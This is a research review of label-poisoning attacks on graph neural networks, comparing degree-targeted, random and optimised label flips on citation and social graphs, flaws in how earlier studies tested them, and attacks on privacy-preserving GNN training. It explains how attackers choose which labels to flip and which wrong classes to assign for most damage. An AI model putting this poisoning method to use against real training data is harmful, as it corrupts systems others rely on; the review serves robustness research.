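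*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) proves that with plain averaging over $k$ layers, the relative influence of other nodes' features on node $x$ matches, in expectation, where a $k$-step random walk from $x$ ends up. The proof assumes that the nonlinear function lets every path through with the same probability. GCN normalisation changes the walk's probabilities. Xu and colleagues call the difference small, especially between nodes of similar degree, but it isn't small for the present question. They divide the influences on each node by their total so that they sum to 1, which removes the larger total that sets the hub apart in the worked example.

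Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *RawlsGCN*, come closest to the pull of a label on the weights. They worked out the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the weights, and showed that it is a sum over nodes in which node $i$ is multiplied by

$$r_i = \sum_j \hat{A}_{ij}$$

$r_i$ is the total that node $i$ collects in one round when every feature is 1, so in the star it is 2.71 for the hub and 0.68 for a leaf. At the last layer only labelled nodes contribute an error, so a wrong label there changes the weights in proportion to the product of $r_i$, the size of the error and the average of the vectors around the node. Kang and colleagues found that $r_i$ tends to rise with degree on real graphs.

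They then changed the normalisation to even out these totals. They measured bias as the variance of the average loss across degrees, so 0 would mean that nodes of every degree have the same average loss. Their graphs included Cora-ML and Amazon-Photo, which has 7,650 products. In the last row of the table, message passing is the same as in a standard GCN, and only the gradient uses a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to 1.

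| Version | Cora-ML accuracy | Cora-ML bias | Amazon-Photo accuracy | Amazon-Photo bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GCN | 80.10% | 0.392 | 79.58% | 0.646 |
| Rows rescaled to sum to 1 | 79.74% | 0.098 | 87.98% | 0.076 |
| GCN-style normalisation applied again | 77.04% | 0.109 | 89.12% | 0.071 |
| Only the gradient changed | 79.34% | 0.232 | 83.70% | 0.186 |

Making each row sum to 1, as plain averaging does, cut the bias to a quarter on Cora-ML and to about an eighth on Amazon-Photo. That fits the prediction, but the comparison is uneven because Kang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own versions and trained the standard GCN with its published settings. Applying a symmetric normalisation a second time reduced the bias about as much, perhaps because it too makes the totals more equal. The last row is better evidence about training, since the model combines features in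 the usual way and only the nodes' influence on the weights differs. There the bias fell by less, so part of the gap between hubs and other nodes seems to come from message passing.

Subramonian and colleagues compared the two normalisations directly. For a linear model with GCN-style normalisation, they proved an upper limit on how much one training step can change the loss at a node. The limit is proportional to the square root of that node's degree. Each training node's contribution to the limit is also scaled by the square root of its own degree and by a measure of how similar the two nodes' neighbourhoods are. In principle, an error at a high-degree training node can therefore move other predictions further, but the actual change may be far below the limit.

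They also trained nonlinear models on eight graphs and tracked the loss of the 100 nodes with the highest degrees and the 100 with the lowest. With GCN-style normalisation, the loss fell faster for the high-degree nodes. With plain averaging on Citeseer, the two loss curves overlapped for about the first 20 passes through the data. This comparison is the clearest evidence that normalisation changes how degree affects learning. However, it measures how quickly a node's own loss falls, not how much its label changes the predictions for other nodes.

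The difference may also fade with enough training. All the models eventually reached their maximum training accuracy, often close to 100%, so they learned the labels of low-degree nodes too. A GCN that trains for long enough will probably fit most wrong labels, whatever the node's degree. If training stops early, wrong labels on hubs may have more effect than wrong labels elsewhere, because the model learns them sooner.

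None of these experiments involved flipping labels. A direct test would flip one label at a time in a fixed set of training nodes and plot the drop in accuracy against degree, once with GCN normalisation and once with plain averages. It would also record the length of each node's diffused feature vector, to see whether degree still helps predict the drop once length is known.

### What works against the attacker

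Even if a hub's label has more influence, the attacker may find few such labels to flip. Tang and colleagues report that 96.45% of the papers in Cora have a degree below 11, as do 97.53% of those in Citeseer. That leaves about 96 papers in Cora with a degree of 11 or more. If the 140 training papers are typical of the graph, only about five of them are in this group. An attacker who can flip 14 labels (10% of the training labels) would then have to use about nine flips on lower-degree papers that aren't really hubs.

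The effects of labelled hubs may offset each other. Two hubs that share many neighbours have similar diffused features, so their labels influence the same predictions by similar amounts. If one label is wrong and the other is right, their effects roughly cancel. Xu and colleagues describe an extreme version of this in the dense core of a social network, where random walks spread so fast that after a few steps the starting point barely matters. Nodes there end up with similar diffused features, so every correct label in the core counteracts a wrong label on one of them.

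Degree-targeted flipping partly avoids this problem because it flips the labels of the top hubs together. But it usually picks each hub's wrong class at random. Each paper in Cora has six possible wrong classes, so two flipped hubs from the same class get the same wrong label only one time in six. Otherwise their effects are split between two wrong classes, which may leave both behind the correct one.

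A wrong label on a hub is also easier to notice. Suppose each neighbour has an 80% chance of sharing a node's true class, independently of the others. A correctly labelled node with one neighbour will disagree with it 20% of the time, so a disagreement is weak evidence that the node's label is wrong. For a correctly labelled node with 20 neighbours, the chance that most of them belong to other classes is below 0.1%, so a defender who sees this pattern has good reason to distrust the node's label.

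The defender doesn't know most of the neighbours' classes and has to rely on the few that have labels or on a model's predictions. Hubs are more exposed here too, because high-degree nodes are much more likely to have a labelled neighbour, as Tang and colleagues found. If 5% of Cora's papers are labelled at random, a paper with 20 neighbours has about a 65% chance of having at least one labelled neighbour, compared with about 15% for a paper with three.

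A hub's diffused features mix those of many papers, mostly from its own class, so they are probably close to typical for that class. A wrong label on the hub therefore pulls on the weights that the whole class depends on, as the attacker wants, but the correct labels in the class pull the same weights the other way. A wrong label on a paper with unusual words may face less opposition from correct labels, but it affects fewer predictions. The ridge formula accounts for both effects, neither of which is captured by degree alone.

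### Hubs as victims

Degree-targeted flipping mislabels hubs to make the model misclassify other nodes. A separate body of work finds that hubs are hard to attack, but there the attacker changes edges to make the model misclassify the hub itself. Those findings don't rule out flipping hub labels, because a node could easily be hard to attack in that way and still be a strong source of error for other nodes.

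Adding one false citation changes much more of the model's input about a paper with two real citations than about a paper with 50. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), which introduced the Nettack attack, reports that high-degree nodes are slightly harder to attack, so it allows the attacker a number of changes equal to the target's degree plus two. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) instead searches for the smallest number of edge changes that works. On Cora and Citeseer this number rises with degree, but for many nodes it is less than half the number of neighbours. A high degree therefore gives a node some protection but doesn't make it safe. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) uses the same pattern to save effort by skipping nodes with a high degree and a large margin (the lead of the predicted class over the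 next one).

In the largest comparison, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), Ngo, Alom and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments on attacks that make the model misclassify chosen nodes. They found the attacks less effective on high-degree nodes, and argue that earlier studies made attacks look stronger than they are because the usual way of picking targets includes too few of these nodes. Their own 50 targets per experiment include the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest.

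Flipping labels leaves every victim's features and neighbours intact, so these results don't carry over directly. An argument by Subramonian and colleagues is more relevant because it doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained. They show that a linear model's chance of confusing a node's class with a given wrong one is at most $1/(1+R)$, where $R$ is the squared average lead of the correct class divided by the variance of that lead. With one layer of plain averaging, their lower limit on $R$ for a node of degree $d_i$ is proportional to $1/(1 + 1/d_i)$. Averaging over more neighbours reduces the variance, so if all else is equal, a hub's limit is up to twice that of a node with a single edge. For example, if $R$ is 4 at degree 1 and 8 at a hub, the chance of confusion is at most 20% at degree 1 and about 11% at the hub.

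The argument assumes that the correct class is ahead on average, which a strong enough label attack could reverse. It also depends on the neighbours' classes. Subramonian and colleagues did not consistently find better results for high-degree nodes on two graphs of Wikipedia pages where linked pages often belong to different classes.

Models are commonly less accurate on low-degree nodes in citation graphs, and defences against edge changes don't remove this gap. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found that the gap is at least as large in current defence models as in undefended ones. If the same holds when labels are wrong, most of the damage from flipping a hub's label will fall on papers with few citations. This is no drawback for an attacker who wants as many errors as possible, since such papers make up nearly all of the graph.

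## Degree-targeted, random and optimised flips compared on citation graphs

Flipping the labels of high-degree nodes reduces a GCN's accuracy more than flipping the same number at random, but in direct comparisons with up to 30% of the labels wrong, the difference is usually less than four percentage points. Attackers who compute which labels to flip can do far more damage, and much of their advantage comes from carefully choosing which incorrect class to assign.

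### When errors are more common on hubs

Kumar and Hemachandra (2025), in *EDN*, made the most recent comparison, although they were studying label noise and not an attack. They imagine an online forum where two helpful users argue and each labels the other "not helpful", so one bad exchange corrupts the labels at both ends of an edge. In their model every edge is noisy with probability $\rho$. In the "veto" version, one noisy edge is enough to change a node's label, so a node of degree $d$ gets a wrong label with probability

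$$1-(1-\rho)^d$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, this probability is 10% for a node with one edge, 27% for three edges, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. In the "majority" version, at least half of a node's edges must be noisy for its label to flip, so high-degree nodes mostly keep their correct labels. Kumar and Hemachandra adjusted $\rho$ so that each version produced the same expected share of wrong labels across the graph, and used uniform noise as the control. The table gives a GCN's accuracy over ten runs, with standard deviations, when every wrong class is equally likely.

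| Graph | Wrong labels | Uniform noise | Mostly low-degree nodes | Mostly high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 5% | 73.9 ± 1.1 | 72.6 ± 0.5 | 72.3 ± 0.7 |
| Citeseer | 25% | 65.6 ± 1.7 | 65.3 ± 1.2 | 61.6 ± 1.4 |
| Citeseer | 45% | 52.5 ± 2.4 | 52.3 ± 1.6 | 43.9 ± 2.2 |
| Cora | 5% | 84.7 ± 0.9 | 85.0 ± 0.4 | 85.2 ± 0.7 |
| Cora | 25% | 76.5 ± 1.5 | 77.5 ± 2.0 | 74.5 ± 2.1 |
| Cora | 45% | 62.3 ± 2.3 | 63.2 ± 2.9 | 57.1 ± 2.5 |
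| Amazon-Photo | 5% | 86.8 ± 1.4 | 83.7 ± 6.3 | 85.1 ± 4.6 |
| Amazon-Photo | 25% | 84.0 ± 3.0 | 78.3 ± 9.4 | 81.9 ± 4.1 |
| Amazon-Photo | 45% | 73.5 ± 5.7 | 75.4 ± 8.8 | 66.9 ± 12.0 |

With 5% of labels flipped, errors on high-degree nodes carry no consistent penalty. With 45% flipped, the penalty is 8.6 points on Citeseer and 5.2 on Cora, well outside the standard deviations. The Amazon-Photo runs vary too much to show a difference.

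Degree may not fully explain the veto version's extra harm. A noisy edge changes the labels at both of its ends, so the veto version also puts wrong labels next to each other, with fewer correct labels nearby to counteract them. The majority version also clusters errors, though probably less strongly, and it does no extra harm on Cora or Citeseer at 25% or 45%, which suggests that degree matters. Kumar and Hemachandra also used many more labels than usual, training on 172 papers from each class of Cora, or 1,204 in total, compared with the usual total of 140.

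Their results offer some support for the earlier prediction that hub labels matter more in a GCN than in a model that takes plain averages. GraphSAGE's default version takes a plain average of a node's neighbours. At 45% noise, moving the errors to hubs lowered its score by 6.7 points on Citeseer, 4.1 on Cora and 4.5 on Amazon-Photo, compared with 8.6, 5.2 and 6.5 for the GCN. The GCN's score also fell more on all three graphs at 25% noise. But the two models differ in other ways, and the differences between their drops are small compared with the variation between runs.

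### The same number of flips, with and without targeting

In 2024, Lingam and colleagues compared degree-targeted label flips with the same number of random flips. Both attacks replace the correct label with a wrong one chosen at random.

| Graph | Training labels flipped | Random | Degree-targeted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 5% | 80.03 ± 1.39 | 79.98 ± 1.57 | 0.05 |
| Cora-ML | 10% | 78.79 ± 2.31 | 76.95 ± 2.25 | 1.84 |
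| Cora-ML | 15% | 76.21 ± 2.93 | 74.28 ± 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Cora-ML | 20% | 74.19 ± 2.84 | 70.41 ± 2.54 | 3.78 |
| CoraFull | 5% | 57.01 ± 0.45 | 55.70 ± 0.42 | 1.31 |
| CoraFull | 10% | 55.21 ± 0.59 | 54.02 ± 0.62 | 1.19 |
| CoraFull | 15% | 54.74 ± 0.73 | 52.86 ± 0.66 | 1.88 |
| CoraFull | 20% | 53.56 ± 0.52 | 51.53 ± 0.71 | 2.03 |
| CoraFull | 30% | 51.29 ± 0.75 | 48.56 ± 0.86 | 2.73 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 1% | 67.14 | 66.56 | 0.58 |
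| ogbn-arxiv | 3% | 67.09 | 66.36 | 0.73 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 5% | 66.90 | 66.12 | 0.78 |

The Cora-ML rows come from an older testing protocol that Lingam and colleagues consider flawed, for reasons explained at the end of this section. The CoraFull rows come from their corrected protocol.

Every gap on CoraFull is larger than both standard deviations, but on Cora-ML only the gap at 20% is. This is a strict test, because standard deviations describe the spread of single runs, and an average over several runs varies less. If each Cora-ML figure averages ten runs, the gap at 20% is about three times its standard error, and the gaps at 10% and 15% are between one and a half and two times theirs. Lingam and colleagues give no standard deviations for ogbn-arxiv, but the gap there has the same sign at all three rates, and 0.78 points is about 380 more mistakes on the 48,603 test papers.

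Another measure of the advantage is the number of random flips needed to do the same harm. Interpolating between the random results on CoraFull, we find that 10% degree-targeted flips match about 18% random ones, and 20% match about 29%. On ogbn-arxiv, 909 degree-targeted flips did more harm than 4,547 random ones, but random flips were nearly harmless there, and raising their rate from 1% to 5% did only 0.24 points more damage.

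The result for seven flips on Cora-ML is odd. These flips target the labelled papers with the highest degrees, so the attack should have its biggest advantage per flip here, but the gap is close to zero. It grows as the attacker goes on to flip papers with fewer citations. It may be that seven wrong labels spread over seven classes are too few to change many predictions, whichever papers they are on.

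### Computing which labels to flip

An optimised attack starts from a problem with two levels. The attacker chooses a set of altered labels $H$, the defender trains a model on them, and the attacker wants that trained model to do badly on the test nodes:

$$\max_{H}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\big(\theta^*(H)\big), \qquad \theta^*(H) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta; H)$$

Here $\theta^*(H)$ denotes the weights learned from the labels $H$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that is high when predictions are poor. $H$ may differ from the true labels on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labelled nodes.

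The attacker would have to retrain the model to test each choice of $H$. With 140 training papers and six possible wrong classes for each, there are more than $10^{29}$ ways to make 14 flips. Exhaustive search is possible only on a toy problem. Lingam and colleagues cut Cora-ML down to 93 papers in three classes, with 19 training labels, and tested every possible flip of one label. The worst flip lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4% on average over ten splits (different divisions of the papers into training, validation and test sets). Some of that drop is probably luck, because each split has only 55 test papers, and the worst of several dozen noisy results will look bad even if no flip is more harmful than the others.

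For larger graphs, attackers replace the inner problem with one that has an exact solution. LafAK, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, was the first such attack for GCNs. It uses the simplified GCN from the previous section, whose weights can be computed directly with the ridge formula. Like the probabilistic solver for label propagation, it replaces the yes-or-no parts of the problem with smooth approximations and improves the flips with gradient steps. Lingam and colleagues believe these approximations weaken the attack.

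LafAK also handles only two classes. On a graph with more, it flips labels only between the two most common classes, although the defender still trains on the whole graph. With a large enough budget, it can run out of labels to flip. To test it at higher flipping rates, Lingam and colleagues let it continue with the next two most common classes.

Their own linear attack keeps the simplified GCN but uses a more convenient objective. Instead of counting mistakes, it tries to minimise the total score that the model gives to the correct classes of the test nodes. That total is a weighted sum of the training labels, so each flip changes it by a fixed amount, whatever the other flips are. Suppose the attacker has already decided to change label $j$ from its true class $a_j$ to $b_j$. The effect on the total is

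$$c_j = \sum_{i:\,y_i = b_j} M_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{i:\,y_i = a_j} M_{ij}$$

where $i$ runs over the test nodes, $y_i$ is the true class of node $i$, and $M_{ij}$ is the influence of label $j$ on node $i$. The best attack is to compute $c_j$ for every label and flip those with the most negative values, up to the budget. This is their Proposition 2, and it turns a search through an enormous number of combinations into sorting a list.

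In a made-up example, a hub's label has a total influence of 3.0 on test papers of its own class and 1.5 on papers of the class it is flipped to, so flipping it changes the support for the correct classes by −1.5. A less connected paper has totals of 2.0 and 0.1, which gives −1.9. The attacker should flip the second label first, even though the hub's label has more influence overall. A flip does the most harm when it takes a lot of support from the original class and gives little to the new one, which degree doesn't measure.

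When the attacker can also choose the wrong classes, Lingam and colleagues write the problem as an integer programme, in which every choice is a yes or a no. Such problems are often slow to solve, but this one can be solved quickly as an ordinary linear programme, which lets the attacker change a label by a fraction. Their Proposition 1 shows that the best solution still consists of whole flips. This is because the effects of the flips add together, so the attacker can find the best wrong class for each label separately and then take the labels with the largest effects.

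The objective improves when the attack lowers the score of a paper the model already misclassifies, even though this creates no new mistake. Lingam and colleagues also formulated a version that counts mistakes directly, but it needs extra binary variables and scales less well to large graphs.

Lingam and colleagues tried two alternatives to the simplified GCN. The kernel attack is the same calculation with a different table of influences, taken from the theory of GCNs with infinitely wide layers. The meta attack uses the real, nonlinear GCN. It runs 15 training steps, works back through them to see how each label affected the result, adjusts the flips and repeats. On average the linear attacks did more damage, although the meta attack would seem the most faithful of the three. The simplified problem behind the linear attacks can be solved exactly, whereas the meta attack solves the real problem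 only approximately.

### How much more damage they do

Under the same older protocol as the table above, flipping 20% of the training labels on Cora-ML reduced a GCN's accuracy to 49.1% with the linear attack that swaps labels between two classes, 70.4% with degree-targeted flips and 74.2% with random flips. On ogbn-arxiv, with 5% flipped, accuracy was 48.2% with the linear attack, 66.1% with degree-targeted flips and 66.9% with random flips. Lingam and colleagues say that the linear attack beats existing attacks on ogbn-arxiv by a significant margin, but at 3% the older probabilistic solver designed for label propagation reduced accuracy further, to 60.6% compared with 62.2% for the linear attack.

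The ogbn-arxiv figure may also be hard to reproduce. Bissessur and colleagues attacked the same graph in 2026. At a rate of 5%, the kernel attack reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 70.0%, and a linear attack free to use any class reduced it to 68.0%. The linear attack brought accuracy down to 39.2% only at a rate of 20%. They split the graph into pieces and attacked each separately because the original code couldn't handle the whole graph, which probably weakened the attacks. They also didn't run the two-class linear attack that produced the 48.2%. The two papers agree better on Cora-ML, where LafAK at 20% reduced accuracy to 61.5% in the 2026 test and 63.5% in the 2024 one.

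The CoraFull results show most clearly where the damage comes from, because Lingam and colleagues varied the choice of nodes and the choice of wrong class separately. For the last row of this table, they ranked the 70 classes by size, paired the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and allowed labels to flip only to the other class in their pair.

| How the attacker chooses nodes | Wrong class | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
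|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Random | 57.0 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 51.3 |
| By degree | Random | 55.7 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 48.6 |
| Linear attack | Random | 57.4 | 54.5 | 48.3 | 40.9 |
| Linear attack | Most likely wrong class | 56.1 | 51.3 | 41.5 | 33.3 |
| Linear attack | Partner class | 56.0 | 50.2 | 38.1 | 27.9 |

With 5% of labels flipped, targeting nodes by degree did at least as much harm as any other method, including the linear attacks. At the same rate, choosing nodes with the linear attack but picking the wrong class at random did no more harm than random flips. Degree is therefore a reasonable guide for an attacker with a small budget on this graph.

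With more flips, degree targeting falls far behind. At 30%, the best linear attack did 23.4 points more harm than random flips. Choosing the nodes well accounts for 10.4 of those points, and choosing which wrong class to assign them accounts for the other 13.0. Ranking nodes by degree gained 2.7 points over random flips, about a quarter of what a better choice of nodes could achieve with the same random classes.

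The linear attack requires much more information than the degree-targeted one, which uses only the list of edges. Its standard form uses the features, the edges and the true classes of the test nodes. Replacing those classes with a model's predictions made almost no difference, but removing the edges weakened the attack. When the attacker built a substitute graph by joining each paper to the 20 with the most similar features, accuracy on Cora-ML was 78.0% instead of 76.6% at a flipping rate of 5%, and 63.2% instead of 55.6% at 20%. So the real edges help the attacker pick labels, as the case for targeting hubs assumes, but an attacker who can't see them can still do a great deal of harm.

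### Why two classes are worse than many

In most of Lingam and colleagues' tests, attacks that could swap labels only between two classes did more harm than attacks that could use any class. This is surprising because an attacker who can use any class could always make the same swaps as the restricted one.

Part of the explanation is how the flips are distributed among the classes. In a training set with 20 papers from each of seven classes, an attacker who spreads 14 flips evenly leaves 18 correct labels in each class, and the two mislabelled papers probably get different wrong labels. If all 14 flips swap papers between two classes, 13 papers in each of those classes keep their correct label and the other 7 all get the same wrong one. With 28 flips, only 6 would keep their correct label and 14 would get the wrong one, so the model would learn to swap the two classes.

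Proposition 3 makes a related point about random flips. Suppose the attacker flips a share $\epsilon$ of a class's labels and divides them equally among $s$ wrong classes. The correct label stays the most common one as long as $1-\epsilon > \epsilon/s$, which means

$$\epsilon < \frac{s}{s+1}$$

With one wrong class the limit is 50%, and with six it is about 86%. Lingam and colleagues show that an ideal classifier trained on such labels is least accurate when $s$ is 1. Their proof uses an approximate formula for accuracy under label noise and assumes that a model trained on clean labels gives the correct class an average probability above one half. The proof also allows each class to have its own single wrong class, as in pairwise noise, so it doesn't cover the further gain from concentrating all the flips in two classes.

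The standard degree-targeted attack wastes part of its budget by spreading its wrong labels over six classes on Cora-ML, or 69 on CoraFull. Lingam and colleagues found that both degree-targeted and random flips did more harm when restricted to two classes.

Kumar and Hemachandra tested a similar change by also running their noise models with a single partner for each class. On Cora, with 45% of the labels wrong, uniform noise left a GCN at 62.3%. Moving the errors to high-degree nodes lowered that to 57.1%, using only the partner class for wrong labels lowered it to 50.5%, and doing both lowered it to 44.3%. On Citeseer the figures were, in the same order, 52.5%, 43.9%, 47.3% and 37.9%. The two effects roughly add up on both graphs, so an attacker who targets hubs can gain a lot by carefully choosing which wrong class to assign.

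A second explanation, for computed attacks, is that the freer any-class attack overfits, finding flips that are perfect against the simplified GCN but less effective against the real one. Lingam and colleagues checked this on Cora-ML by training the victim first with squared error, as the attack assumes, and then with the loss that GCNs normally use. At a flipping rate of 20%, the switch raised accuracy by 8.4 points under the any-class attack and lowered it by 0.8 points under the two-class attack. The any-class attack was stronger against a model with untuned settings, leaving accuracy at 54.8% compared with 60.1%, but it lost that lead once the defender tuned the model.

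The advantage of two classes isn't universal, though. Bissessur and colleagues compared the two-class kernel attack with the any-class linear attack on undefended GCNs.

| Graph | Two classes, 20% | Any class, 20% | Two classes, 30% | Any class, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 53.8 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 35.6 |
| Citeseer | 36.8 | 61.7 | 33.2 | 41.0 |
| PubMed | 48.2 | 60.2 | 35.2 | 49.9 |

The two-class attack was much stronger on Citeseer and PubMed but weaker on Cora-ML, possibly in part because swapping two classes can cause errors only on papers in those classes. PubMed has three classes, so two of them cover most of the graph, while on Cora-ML five classes remain largely unaffected. That doesn't explain the result on Citeseer, which has six classes. The two attacks also rely on different simplified models, so they differ in more than the number of classes they target.

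### Six flaws in earlier tests

Lingam and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier papers overstated the effect of these attacks by testing them against a careless defender, and they list six flaws in those tests. A first version of this work, *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023), reported that correcting the tests changed results on Cora-ML by up to 19.37%.

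Class balance had the largest effect on average. The usual training set has the same number of papers from every class, although the classes differ in size. LafAK attacks the two most common classes, which have no more labels than any other class in a balanced training set, so a few flips can overwhelm them. Drawing the training papers at random gives large classes more labels, and this weakened the computed attacks by up to 17 points. The effect of random and degree-targeted flips changed less, since neither depends on particular classes.

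Earlier papers also trained the victim model with default settings chosen for clean labels. A real defender would notice the poor accuracy and try other settings. Lingam and colleagues let the defender test 20 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. Each combination takes about 16 seconds to test on an old graphics card. The model recovered much of its accuracy, especially at high flipping rates and against computed attacks.

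Two of the flaws concern the validation set. On Cora-ML, it had 500 papers, while the training set had 140. A defender with that many labels would train on most of them, so Lingam and colleagues made the two sets equal in size. They plot the effect but don't give a number for it.

The validation labels were also all correct, which assumes that the attacker could reach only the training set. If a defender had labels known to be clean, the attack would be pointless, because the defender could train on those labels instead. Lingam and colleagues trained a GCN on 20 clean validation papers per class, ignored the poisoned training set, and got 85.3% on Cora-ML, 75.6% on Citeseer and 82.4% on PubMed. They propose letting the attacker flip labels anywhere in the labelled set, then splitting that set into training and validation papers in ten different ways. Unlike the other corrections, this one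 made every attack stronger, because the defender could no longer use clean labels to tell when the model began to learn false ones.

The remaining two flaws are about reporting. Earlier studies gave no standard deviation across splits, although a GCN trained on 140 papers depends heavily on which 140 they are, so Lingam and colleagues report the average and the spread over ten splits. Earlier studies also attacked only ordinary models, so Lingam and colleagues include models built to withstand wrong labels, which offered some protection.

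Together, the corrections reduced LafAK's measured damage on Cora-ML by about 9 points on average over four models. The reduction was larger for the meta attack. At a 5% flipping rate, GCN accuracy under this attack was 61.8% with the old protocol, making it the strongest attack in that test, and 79.8% with the new one. For the two-class linear attack, the new protocol raised measured accuracy from 66.8% to 76.6% at a 5% flipping rate and from 49.1% to 55.6% at 20%.

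The corrected results for degree-targeted flips on Cora-ML are available only as curves, and only for a version that swaps labels between two classes. The linear attack clearly beats this version on average, although the degree-targeted attack was sometimes the strongest on single splits of Cora-ML and Citeseer. The 3.78-point gap at 20% could be larger or smaller in a fair test, because tuning helps the defender and poisoned validation labels help the attacker. The only table that compares degree-targeted with random flips across repeated splits under the corrected protocol is for CoraFull, where the gap is between 1.2 and 2.7 points.

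## An attack on citation and social graphs with private training data

In March 2026, Varun and colleagues tried degree-targeted flipping on two social networks and two citation graphs, and reported much larger losses than the controlled comparisons did. On Facebook, a GCN that scored about 84% without false labels scored 45% when the attacker flipped half of all labels. They attacked a GCN trained on data that users had scrambled for privacy, which changes how labels enter the model. It is also unclear how much of the loss is damage to the model, because false labels in the test set would produce nearly the same scores.

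### Training on scrambled data

Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez designed the system under attack. They wanted a server to train a graph neural network on a social network without seeing anyone's real features or labels. The server knows who is connected to whom, but each user's device adds noise to the features and labels before sending them, which is known as local differential privacy.

The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much a noisy report can reveal. The probability of sending a given report can differ by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$ between any two values a user might hold. This maximum is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 55 at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 3,000 at $\varepsilon = 8$. The report reveals nothing at $\varepsilon = 0$. A smaller budget therefore means more privacy and more noise. The system has one budget for features, $\varepsilon_x$, and another for labels, $\varepsilon_y$.

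To report features, the device picks $m$ of them at random and sends a zero for each of the others. For each feature it picked, it tosses a biased coin and sends +1 or −1. If the feature has value $x$ on a scale from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, the probability of sending +1 is

$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon_x/m}+1} + \frac{x-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon_x/m}-1}{e^{\varepsilon_x/m}+1}$$

Suppose the features are 0 or 1, the budget is 1 and the device reports on a single feature. It then sends +1 with probability 73% if the true value is 1 and 27% if it is 0. The server rescales the reports to be correct on average, but any single one is nearly useless. Varun and colleagues found that features between 0 and 1 ended up ranging from −178.5 to 179.5.

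The server removes much of this noise by averaging. If neighbours have similar features and their noise is independent, the average over four neighbours has half the typical error of one report, and the average over 100 has a tenth. Many users have too few neighbours for this to work in one round, so the server repeats the averaging. Each round brings in people one step further away. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez call this procedure KProp, and it has no trainable weights and runs before the neural network.

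Labels go through a simpler scrambler. With $C$ classes, the device reports the true class with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon_y}}{e^{\varepsilon_y}+C-1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the wrong classes at random. The share of labels that this makes wrong depends on the number of classes as well as the budget.

| Graph | Classes | Wrong labels at $\varepsilon_y = 1$ | At $\varepsilon_y = 2$ | At $\varepsilon_y = 4$ |
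|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 69% | 45% | 10% |
| PubMed | 3 | 42% | 21% | 4% |
| Facebook | 4 | 52% | 29% | 5% |
| LastFM | 10 | 77% | 55% | 14% |

The server also averages the reported labels along the edges, and uses the class with the most support around each node as its training label. This denoising method, called Drop, relies on homophily. If most of a user's friends come from the same country as the user, their reports can correct an error in the user's own.

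This system therefore spreads labels along edges before training starts, unlike a plain GCN. A wrong label on a high-degree node enters the average of every neighbour, so such a node might be a better target than usual. But the averaging is meant to let correct labels outweigh wrong ones, and it works the same way whether the wrong labels come from privacy noise or an attacker.

Varun and colleagues attacked only this design, which is no longer the newest of its kind. In *Going Deeper into Locally Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier private methods distort the data enough to reduce accuracy, and they report better results with their own system, UPGNET.

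### Flipping the labels of the best-connected nodes

Varun and colleagues used the usual degree-targeted attack, which gives the chosen nodes random wrong labels, but they ranked every node in the graph by degree instead of only the training nodes. The altered labels then go through the privacy scrambler like any others. The scrambler gives little protection, because with the label budget of 4 in these experiments, it leaves about 90% of the attacker's labels on Cora unchanged and turns fewer than 2% back into the true class.

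The true labels in this system are hard to reach because the server never holds them. An attacker has to change them on the users' side, by taking over devices or persuading people to lie. Flipping 10% of the labels on Facebook means doing this for the 2,247 best-connected pages in the graph, and flipping 50% means doing it for 11,235. The higher rates are better read as a stress test than as a realistic attack.

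Varun and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% to 50% of all nodes and tested a GCN, GraphSAGE and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Their curves cover the full range of rates, with a feature budget of 8. Without an attack, the GCN scored 79.9% on Cora, 78.6% on PubMed, 85.3% on Facebook and 78.6% on LastFM. GraphSAGE scored within about 2.5 points of the GCN on every graph. GAT scored 81% on PubMed but only 56% to 57% on the other three graphs.

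They give exact results under attack only for the GCN, with the feature budget reduced to 1. The next table shows the GCN's accuracy with 16 rounds of feature averaging. It also includes results for a second attack, node injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes with random features and labels and connects them to existing high-degree nodes.

| Graph | 10% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped | 10% new nodes | 50% new nodes |
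|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70.2 | 53.6 | 39.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| PubMed | 74.0 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
| Facebook | 76.6 | 60.9 | 44.7 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| LastFM | 66.2 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 74.4 | 74.9 |

Injecting nodes seems far less damaging than flipping labels. It had almost no effect, even when the new nodes made up a third of the enlarged graph. Varun and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's lack of knowledge, since adding random nodes is a crude attack, and to the noise that the model already has to handle.

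### Averaging and the privacy budget

Varun and colleagues conclude that the number of averaging rounds has no significant effect on accuracy under either attack. This is roughly right from four rounds onwards, where the changes are small, but accuracy rose considerably over the first few rounds. With 10% of LastFM's labels flipped, the GCN scored 41.0% with no feature averaging, 59.7% with two rounds and 66.2% with sixteen. On Cora, the scores were 51.2%, 64.9% and 70.2%.

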